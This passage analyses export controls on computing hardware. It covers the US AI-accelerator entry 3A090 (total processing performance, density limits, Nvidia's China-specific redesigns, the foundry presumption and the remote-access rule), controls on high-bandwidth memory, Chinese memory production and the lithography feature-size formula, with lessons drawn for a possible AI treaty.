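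The 70,000 figure is a theoretical speed, which does not guarantee that a cluster can run every program well. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. But the officials also said that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters.

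Raising the threshold did not solve the problem of clusters built from unlisted parts, and changing the formula would not have solved it either. Commerce's technical advisers examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and none dealt with such clusters. An APP rating can be correct for every computer in a shipment without measuring the performance of the cluster a buyer will build from a hundred of them.

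### Whether the controls bought time

A control can be worth having even if a buyer eventually gets around it, because the buyer may pay more, lose months or years, or have to manage without the manufacturer's help. Goodman and colleagues judged that the Cold War controls had worked "beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of communist countries secretly obtaining and using powerful Western computers. The fastest computer that the Soviet Union put into series production in the 1980s performed 94 million floating-point operations a second, while the American Cray-1 had reached a peak of 160 million in the 1970s.

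The gap was still wide in 1998, when GAO reported estimates that Russia was 3 to 10 years behind the West. India's best machines were thought to reach about 2,000 MTOPS and China's about 2,500, and both countries used American processor designs or chips. An Energy Department study that year concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, particularly if a ban on nuclear tests left simulation as the main way to improve a design.

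Export controls do not explain the whole gap. The Soviet Union had a weak microelectronics industry, and Russia's computer projects ran out of money and customers after 1991. Nuclear test data also mattered more to weapons designers than faster computers did, so limits on computers could slow only part of their work. The evidence supports a delay of some years for the most demanding uses, but nobody has separated the effect of the controls from the effects of these other factors.

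The controls also gave some buyers a reason to build their own machines. India installed an American Cray supercomputer at its weather bureau in 1986, under conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by the restrictions and the price, built the Param, a supercomputer made from commercially available processors, and introduced it in 1992. By 1995 India and its foreign customers had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, Germany and Britain.

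## Defining a controlled AI accelerator

APP, the speed measure for computers, suits AI accelerators badly. When the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, it therefore wrote a new entry for them, 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the entry as it stood in February 2025. Later rules have changed which sales need a licence, but apparently not the performance limits.

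### Total Processing Performance

The entry's main measure is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and multiplying large tables of numbers consists almost entirely of this step. MacTOPS is how many trillion MACs the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. Datasheets by convention count one MAC as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. A chip therefore reaches 4,800 TPP with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

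Most accelerators offer several number formats. Shorter numbers are less precise but need smaller circuits, so a chip can typically process twice as many 8-bit numbers a second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. The table gives Nvidia's published peak speeds, rounded, in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP | TPP per square millimetre |
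|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 1,980 | Not offered | 15,840 | 19.5 |
| H20 (2024) | 148 | 296 | Not offered | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| B300 (2025) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | About 34 |

The A100 scores 4,992 in every format shown. The B300 scores 36,000 at 16 and 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits, because Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit circuits, which are mainly useful for running finished models. The entry uses the highest score, so a manufacturer can't keep a chip's score low by making it fast only in an unusual format. But this makes the B300 look 50% faster than it is for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers. Anyone using TPP to compare two countries' stocks of chips would have to allow for that.

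Datasheets often print a second, larger figure for "sparse" tables, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The H100's 8-bit figure doubles with sparsity, which would give it a TPP of 31,680. The control-list entry counts only dense tables, in which the chip skips nothing.

Officials take a chip's speed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature, so they don't have to test the chip. An exporter can classify most chips in a few minutes with a datasheet and a calculator. Like the older computer measures, however, TPP is a theoretical peak, and it doesn't measure how quickly a chip can read its memory or exchange data with other chips.

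### Performance density and the cut-offs

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. A designer could split the H100 into four small chips of 3,960 TPP each, all under a limit of 4,800, and the buyer could link them together. The entry therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres and would be the same for each quarter of the H100 as for the whole chip.

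Only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
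| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

(Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory.)

The density limits mean that a chip needs a lot of silicon to stay off the list. A chip with just under 2,400 TPP needs an area of about 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, which makes it nearly as big as the H100, at 814 square millimetres. The H20 is built on the H100's silicon with much of it switched off, so each one takes up about as much factory capacity as an H100 but delivers 15 per cent of its TPP. Above 2,400 TPP, a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres, which is more than a lithography tool can print as a single piece.

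Chips below 1,600 TPP fall outside both paragraphs, whatever their density. About ten chips just under that limit would match an H100's TPP, but the buyer would have to pay for extra network equipment and accept slower communication between the chips.

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The original entry came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. It covered chips that had a speed equivalent to at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, such as the A100. It did not include density. The data-exchange condition reflected how developers train large models, on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

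By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The company said buyers could not reprogram it to go faster. The H800 followed in 2023. It had the full 15,840 TPP of the H100, more than three times the limit, but the control did not cover it because its links also ran at 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The second condition was supposed to make such large-scale training difficult, but the slower links had not prevented it.

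The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and introduced the current paragraphs .a and .b. This put the A800 and H800 on the list from 17 November 2023, about a year after the A800 appeared. One commenter on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. The bureau disagreed, but it consulted its technical advisory committees and simplified the calculation. It was less willing to give companies more notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let buyers in China stockpile parts.

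Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. At 2,400, its density would have put it in paragraph .b. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic performance severely but given it faster memory than the original H100, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with about 3,350. For the 70-gigabyte model described earlier, those memory speeds allow about 57 words or pieces of words a second on the unlisted H20 and 48 on the listed H100.

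In both redesigns, Nvidia lowered the property that the rule measured and kept or improved others that customers valued. The density rule did force Nvidia to give up much more in the second redesign than in the first, because it applied to the chip's arithmetic performance, whereas Nvidia could reduce link speed without changing the rest of the chip.

### The licensing decisions on the H20 and H200

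In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Press reports gave the new limits as 1,400 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, 1,100 for links to other chips, or 1,700 for the two combined. Such a letter takes effect at once, so a chip doesn't stay on sale for a year as the A800 did. But the published entry did not change, so other suppliers and foreign governments can't read the limit in the regulations.

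The government reversed its position in July and said it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits for case-by-case review at 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's published figures imply about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second for the MI325X, which is within both limits.

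The limits are thus just above two products that the president had already named. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is a fair principle, but the January rule contains no explanation of why the risk changed at 21,000. A treaty body that chose its thresholds this way would have trouble defending them to a company whose product measured 21,500.

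The January rule contains some useful defences against another round of redesign. It applies to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. The cap on sales to China depends on American sales of the same product, so a version made only for China would have an allowance of zero. Applicants must declare the chip's link speed, memory capacity and peak power use as well as its TPP and memory speed, and must explain any change in the specifications since launch. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first to qualify.

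None of this guaranteed sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Bloomberg Law).

### Gaming cards and inference chips

The processors in gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, and gamers buy them in very large numbers. The entry therefore exempts a chip if it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and its TPP is below 4,800.

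Nvidia's RTX 4080, for instance, has about 3,100 TPP and a density of about 8.2. It would fall under paragraph .a if it were sold for data centres, but it is exempt as a gaming card. The RTX 4090 has about 5,280 TPP, so it is on the list however Nvidia markets it. Exporters of such cards can, however, use a licence exception that does not exist for data-centre chips in the same paragraph. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,710 TPP, and later the RTX 5090 D, at about 4,750.

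The word "marketed" makes this purpose test easier to apply than the nuclear one, because an official who can't discover what a designer intended can read the company's product pages. But buyers can use a chip in ways the company doesn't advertise. In 2023 the press described workshops in China that removed the processors from RTX 4090 cards and mounted them on boards suited to servers. The ceiling of 4,800 limits the performance of each card but not the number of cards a buyer can get, which was also the weakness of the computer thresholds of the 1990s.

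The entry does not exempt chips meant only for inference, which means running a trained model.

Nvidia's L4 is a small, low-power card for running models and processing video. It has about 1,940 TPP, an eighth of the H100's, but its processor is so compact that its density is about 6.6. That places it in paragraph .a, alongside the H100. The American company Groq's first inference chip performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it 6,000 TPP and also puts it in paragraph .a. It has only 230 megabytes of memory on the chip and no high-bandwidth memory, so running one large model takes hundreds of chips, and training one would be impractical.

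The H20 was well suited to inference but stayed off the list until officials intervened by letter. Total processing performance (TPP) is therefore a poor measure for limiting who can run large models unless it is combined with a limit on memory speed. The entry also covers some chips that it could safely leave out if the aim is to limit training.

An exemption for inference chips would be hard to write, though. Training and inference use the same multiplications, and "designed for inference" would depend on a manufacturer's description of its own product. Developers also now train models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, and most of the computing in that kind of training is inference. A safer exemption would cover chips that lack a feature an inspector could measure and a buyer could not add later, such as fast links to other chips.

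### The foundry presumption

A foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies have designed, can measure a design's size and knows how it will print the chip. But it can't easily work out the finished chip's TPP, so it depends on what its customer tells it. In 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes products apart, found silicon made by the foundry TSMC in an AI accelerator from Huawei, a Chinese company that American rules barred from buying that silicon. TSMC had apparently made it for another customer.

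The January 2025 rule responded by reversing the burden of proof. When a foundry or a packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, roughly one made with 16-nanometre technology or better, officials presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres. The exporter must get a licence where one applies unless it can rebut the presumption. In the version of February 2025 it could do so in three ways:

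- An approved or authorised chip designer could attest to a TPP and density below the limits.
- The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list could attest to the same thing.

The transistor count is a substitute for TPP that the foundry can check without trusting its customer. The foundry multiplies the silicon area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 130 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre chip has at most 26 billion transistors and passes. A 250-square-millimetre chip could have 32.5 billion, so the foundry would have to count them from the design files. Phone processors have around 20 billion and pass easily.

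For chips without high-bandwidth memory the allowance rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by mistake. A later paragraph also has "below 30 billion" where the sense requires the opposite.)

Transistor count, the substitute for total processing performance (TPP), does not always give the same result. Groq's inference chip has about 27 billion transistors, few enough for a foundry to rebut the presumption that the chip is controlled, but its TPP puts it on the list. Even when a chip passes the transistor test, an exporter who knows its real TPP needs whatever licence the entry requires.

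Under the nuclear test of "especially designed or prepared", an item falls outside the list if nobody can show what its designer intended, whereas the foundry presumption keeps an item on the list when evidence is missing. The presumption helps most when a buyer is hiding something, as Pakistan's agents were when they ordered inverters in the 1970s. British officials had to find out what those inverters were for, but under a presumption the sellers would have had to show that the inverters had a non-nuclear purpose.

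A presumption also shifts the burden of uncertainty to honest companies, and small or foreign ones may struggle to overcome it. The bureau tightened this rule in November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), it removed the two transistor-count routes for designers in certain countries, including China, Singapore and Malaysia, or with parent companies there. It also required a licence for a foundry to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised because of where they are headquartered, so those without approval faced immediate disruption.

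The presumption is workable partly because only a handful of foundries can make advanced chips, and each has the staff to do the paperwork. It would be less workable if every shop that sells graphics cards had to prove what the cards are not for.

### From single chips to total capacity

Entry 3A090 applies to each chip individually, but a developer's capacity depends on how many chips it can use at once. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American attempt to control the total. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule addressed the spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026) and set allowances in total TPP. A buyer in most countries could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s,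 without a licence. The rule also restricted the weights of some advanced models.

The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (RIN 0694-AK50), formally ended it when it took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed the country tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the idea of counting total TPP but applied it to a narrower group of users.

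An exporter now needs a licence to send listed accelerators to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. Dividing the threshold by the H100's TPP of 15,840 gives 757. The same capacity takes only 222 B300s, so the permitted number of chips falls as chips get faster, without any change to the rule.

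DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. A customer with 757 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, could repeat that training in about five months. The threshold would prevent a Chinese company from renting the tens of thousands of chips that a leading developer uses, but it would still allow substantial work. It also limits capacity at any one time, not total computing over a year, so a customer could do more computing by renting for longer.

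Several provisions deal with attempts to divide or disguise the capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "linked data centers", which share work over a network, count as a single data centre. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point, and one that was already doing so had 90 days to get one. Here too the government has moved the burden of proof to the seller. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre can't or won't provide it, Holland & Knight note, officials will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

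The bureau kept one exemption based on purpose. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to customers, does not need a licence, although the supplier has to file a report. The bureau could not make this distinction with a list of chips. The exemption also requires someone to check what the chips are running, which American officials never managed to do with exported supercomputers.

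The rule leaves some uncertainty about whether the 12,000,000 limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. The National Law Review describes it as access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies" and call the counting method a key issue for comments from industry. If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could serve ten Chinese firms with 700 H100s each and stay within it. The licence requirement applies to listed accelerators, so it appears not to cover a data centre with only chips below the 3A090 limits.

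The new rule also faces a legal objection. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to that advice, and adds that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it this kind of authority.

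The bureau nevertheless maintains that part of the restriction is old. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says that those words always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company was renting more than half of the computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that this may surprise many companies that built data centres in South-East Asia assuming the opposite. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by covering the supply of computing, as well as the export of chips, in its articles, since a list of goods is a doubtful basis for controlling a service.

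## Defining controlled high-bandwidth memory

Export controls on finished accelerators have little effect on companies that make their own. Huawei and other Chinese firms design accelerators that Chinese factories can produce, so they do not need to import the finished chips. In 2024, however, these firms still relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that December the United States added HBM to its control list.

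### Why a treaty might list memory separately

HBM arrives at the packaging plant as a separate product, so an accelerator designer needs an HBM supplier as well as a factory to make the processor. With Micron's older HBM2E memory, each processor typically uses four to six stacks. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites one industry estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

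Memory speed limits how quickly a chip can run a large model, but operators can ease this limit by processing many users' requests together. The chip then reads the model's weights once to produce the next word for every user, although it must also read separate stored data for each conversation.

HBM also has very few suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had about 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). These Counterpoint Research figures appear in CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian report that relays Reuters. The first two companies are South Korean and the third is American, so two governments could control nearly all exports if they agreed. The notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring HBM production partly because of this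 concentration.

### The density formula in entry 3A090.c

The new entry appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It covers HBM if

memory bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or package > 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

The bureau used density instead of plain bandwidth for much the same reason that it uses performance density for processors. If the limit were 1,000 gigabytes a second per stack, a memory maker could sell two stacks of 600 each, and the buyer would get more bandwidth than one listed stack provides. A density limit prevents this because splitting a stack into smaller ones doesn't change its density.

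The entry applies whether or not the memory meets the standards set by JEDEC, an industry body, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by slightly changing the connections and renaming the memory.

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. HBM2, an older generation, has 1,024 lines, and its slower versions carry about 2 billion bits a second on each, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. That gives 2,048 billion bits, or 256 gigabytes, a second. HBM3E, which made up most HBM sales in mid-2026, has a maximum bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Micron advertises more than 2,800 gigabytes a second for HBM4, the newest generation in mass production.

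The area is harder to establish. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates it at 100 to 125 square millimetres for the older stacks. The table applies that range to all three generations. Newer stacks may be somewhat larger, so the last column shows how large each would have to be to reach the limit.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 100–125 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 |
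|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, slower version | 256 | 2.05–2.56 | 128 mm² |
| HBM3E | 1,228 | 9.8–12.3 | 614 mm² |
| HBM4 | 2,800 | 22–28 | 1,400 mm² |

All three are on the list. HBM2's listing depends on the estimated stack area, but HBM3E would still be listed if its stacks were four times as large as assumed.

The last column also shows a possible weakness. If a stack comes inside a package, the exporter divides bandwidth by the area of the package. A manufacturer could therefore take slow HBM2 off the list by enlarging its package from 120 to 130 square millimetres. HBM3E would need a package about five times the size of the stack, which would fit badly beside a processor, but a buyer might be able to remove the stack. The accelerator entry prevents a similar trick by counting only advanced silicon towards the area. A treaty could do the same for memory by always using the area of the stack.

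### Who needs a licence

The December 2024 rule required a licence to send listed HBM to Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. It also required one for deliveries anywhere else if the exporter knew that the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in one of those places. Applications to supply such companies face a presumption of denial, but there is a presumption of approval for sales to, say, a European company's plant in China.

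Most HBM comes from South Korea, so the control depends heavily on a separate rule under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. A treaty that included South Korea would not need that claim.

The bureau gave exporters until 31 December 2024 to comply. Chinese buyers had expected the rule for months, and Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules*, which relays Reuters. Because memory stores well, a treaty that announced its list long before applying it would encourage the same stockpiling.

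### Counting stacks out and back

Some older HBM can go to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Slow HBM2 qualifies on the area estimate above, but the fastest HBM2, at about 410 gigabytes a second, probably doesn't.

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging plant without using a distributor. The finished chip must also generally stay below the accelerator limits.

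A packaging plant owned by an American or allied company confirms in writing to the memory maker that it has packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the named designer. Any other plant must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks and compares the total with the number shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must find out why before sending the chips on to the designer or shipping any more memory. If it can't explain the discrepancy, it must report it within 60 days.

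This resembles how IAEA inspectors account for uranium, but on a smaller scale and with the seller doing the counting. In a shipment of 10,000 stacks, 100 could go missing without crossing the reporting threshold, enough for 16 accelerators with six stacks each. That loss is tolerable for one shipment of old memory, but a treaty that applied the same allowance to hundreds of thousands of current stacks would need to track cumulative losses.

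### Memory already attached to a processor

Entry 3A090.c does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. That product is instead controlled as an accelerator if it exceeds the accelerator limits. The entry still covers a stack attached to a chip that only controls the memory's connections, so a seller can't avoid the control by adding such a chip.

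The bureau argued that the limits on finished chips adequately covered the memory inside them. The H20 suggests otherwise, because those limits do not restrict memory speed. Nvidia could sell Chinese customers an H20 containing HBM that Samsung could not have sold separately to a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development* (2024) predicted within a day after the rule took effect that memory makers might direct more of their output to the H20. Nvidia could sell HBM to China this way until the government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

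The January 2026 rule for chips such as the H200 uses a better measure. Its memory limit applies to the total bandwidth between the processor and all its dynamic random access memory (DRAM), according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and HBM is a stacked form of it. A treaty that listed HBM would also need a similar limit on finished chips, or buyers could import the memory inside a weak processor.

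### A fixed limit and faster memory

The bureau stated in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded its limit. The limit therefore separates HBM from other kinds of memory rather than fast HBM from slow HBM, and it does this quite well. The memory chips on a recent gaming card each deliver about 112 gigabytes a second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, or about 0.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. That bandwidth density would have to triple to reach the limit.

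Bandwidth per stack has risen elevenfold from slow HBM2 to HBM4 in about ten years, doubling roughly every three years. The old computer thresholds became obsolete when ordinary machines exceeded them, which has not yet happened with the HBM threshold. The exception for densities below 3.3 will become obsolete sooner, because it will cover almost nothing once manufacturers stop making HBM2.

The limit will become a problem if HBM spreads to everyday products. The bureau already expects some consumer electronics to contain it. A licence requirement that now affects a few chip designers could then affect makers of phones or laptops. The treaty body would have to raise the limit or exempt those products.

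A single limit also treats very different shipments alike, even though a thousand HBM4 stacks provide as much bandwidth as eleven thousand slow HBM2 stacks. The nuclear entry for heavy water avoids this problem by counting deuterium atoms instead of litres. An AI treaty could similarly set each buyer's yearly allowance in total gigabytes per second. Faster stacks would then use up the allowance sooner, and nobody would have to rewrite the entry for each generation of memory.

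### Accelerators without HBM

Entry 3A090.c covers only DRAM, so a designer can also use other memory, such as static memory (SRAM), which sits on the processor itself. The January 2026 bandwidth limit also leaves out memory on the processor. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. Holding a 70-gigabyte model would take at least 305 of Groq's first inference chips, which rely on SRAM alone.

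HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, the ordinary DRAM usually used in servers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. But DDR5 is much slower. It transfers at most 51.2 gigabytes a second, according to TechTarget's *high bandwidth memory*, so a designer would need 24 units to match the bandwidth of one HBM3E stack.

That is difficult because a circuit board has room for only so many data lines to one processor, about 384 according to Micron's paper on HBM2E, whereas a single HBM stack has at least 1,024. Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 gaming card has 512 lines to faster memory chips and reaches 1,792 gigabytes a second without HBM. That is less than half the H20's bandwidth but enough to run many useful models.

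These substitutes weaken a limit on inference more than a limit on training the largest models, because training has to move far more data between many chips. A treaty that aimed to limit inference would have to measure the finished accelerator's memory, whatever type of memory it used.

### Chinese production in late 2026

The entry will matter less if China can make enough HBM itself. The main candidate to supply it is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) ranks CXMT as the world's fourth-largest DRAM producer, with 9 per cent of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

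CXMT reportedly began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024. In late 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* judged that the three leading firms were still more than two generations ahead, and that reaching HBM3E or HBM4 would be a tremendous achievement for China. CXMT had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April its orders for materials were still only large enough to make samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*.

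Later in 2026 CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. This was "risk production", an early run before a manufacturer has fully qualified its process. The chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory. CNews reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of the output met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and that its performance was closer to HBM3. At those rates CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones.

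Most of this comes from anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* notes that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project and concludes that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Huawei ships HBM of its own design but does not name the manufacturer.

The shortage appears to be raising costs. According to CNews, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese accelerator makers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026. HBM was expensive everywhere that year, so the controls account for only part of the increase.

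CXMT has the money to keep trying. It made a profit of 54.4 billion yuan (about 8 billion dollars) in the third quarter, mostly because the AI boom has raised the price of ordinary memory. TrendForce expected the American rule to push Chinese designers towards domestic HBM, and those designers are now waiting to buy from CXMT. The rule has probably both delayed Chinese accelerators and increased the incentive to build a rival supply of HBM. The United States has also tried to slow the growth of that supply by restricting tools for making HBM and naming particular firms. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes one of these firms, XMC, a subsidiary of the Chinese memory maker YMTC that was developing HBM.

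In late 2026 the United States still barred SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling HBM separately to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the data-centre control in the November rule on remote computing does not cover HBM. A temporary general licence lets some companies from outside China keep using Chinese plants in their supply chains, but it covers HBM only until 31 December 2026 unless the bureau extends it.

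### Nuclear components and memory stacks

The nuclear trigger list would cover a part like HBM only if its maker had especially designed or prepared it for a listed plant. Entry 3A090.c has no such test and covers every stack above the limit, including one for a weather-forecasting supercomputer.

A test based on what a product was designed for would not work well for HBM. Manufacturers build most stacks to a common standard, so the same product can go into an AI accelerator, a scientific computer or network equipment, and a seller could truthfully deny having designed it for AI. A measurable limit, like the one the nuclear suppliers eventually adopted for inverters, burdens some harmless trade, but less so for HBM because AI accelerators are by far its largest use.

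The nuclear lists are a more useful model for what happens after a sale, since one imported pump can put a reactor's fuel under safeguards. The American HBM entry mostly blocks sales. Under a treaty, a country could instead buy HBM on the condition that it declared every accelerator containing the imported stacks and let inspectors monitor them. The American licence exception already traces stacks as far as the packaging plant, but inspectors would have to follow the finished chips into data centres. A buyer could still put domestic memory in undeclared accelerators, so inspectors would have less access as CXMT's output grew.

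## Defining controlled lithography and other chipmaking tools

CXMT and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's AI processors, can expand only as fast as they can equip their factories, and both still depend heavily on foreign machines. The most important of these are lithography tools, which supplier governments describe by the wavelength of their light, the smallest feature they can print, and their overlay, which is how accurately they align one layer of a chip with the layer below.

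### The feature-size formula

Regulators can define EUV tools by wavelength alone. The American entry, 3B001, covers wafer-printing machines whose light has a wavelength shorter than the 193 nanometres of DUV tools. DUV tools are harder to sort because chipmakers use them to make car chips as well as advanced processors. The most capable DUV tools are immersion machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer so the lens can focus light arriving at steeper angles.

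For these machines the lists estimate the smallest printable feature with a standard formula from optics:

feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. K depends on many details of the manufacturing process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. Two factories with the same machine can therefore achieve different values of K. A control list has to classify the machine before anyone knows what value a factory will achieve with it, so the list must specify a value of K.

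The Wassenaar list uses 0.35, and so did the United States until October 2023, when it switched to 0.25. Both versions list a DUV machine only if the formula gives 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, which gives:

- with the old constant, 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50.0 nanometres
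- with the new constant, 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

The new constant put immersion machines on the list, although neither the machines nor the 45-nanometre limit had changed. Any constant below about 0.315 would have had the same effect. Older "dry" DUV machines, which have no water layer, reach a numerical aperture of about 0.93. Even with the new constant, their calculated resolution is 52 nanometres, so they remain off the list.

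The change had a reasonable technical basis. ASML rates its NXT:1980i, the immersion model that Chinese firms have bought most, at 38 nanometres, and the old formula gave a worse resolution than that. But few people outside the industry would notice a different constant in a technical note. If an AI treaty made such notes easier to change than limits, officials could add a whole class of machines to the list without changing a limit.

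### The overlay limits

On feature size alone, the new constant would have listed every immersion machine, so the United States narrowed the entry with an overlay test. The entry covers immersion machines with a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 2.4 nanometres or less, and treats those at 1.50 nanometres or less (about the width of seven silicon atoms) more strictly. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer, and the overlay figure describes how closely a machine can align a new pattern with one it printed earlier.

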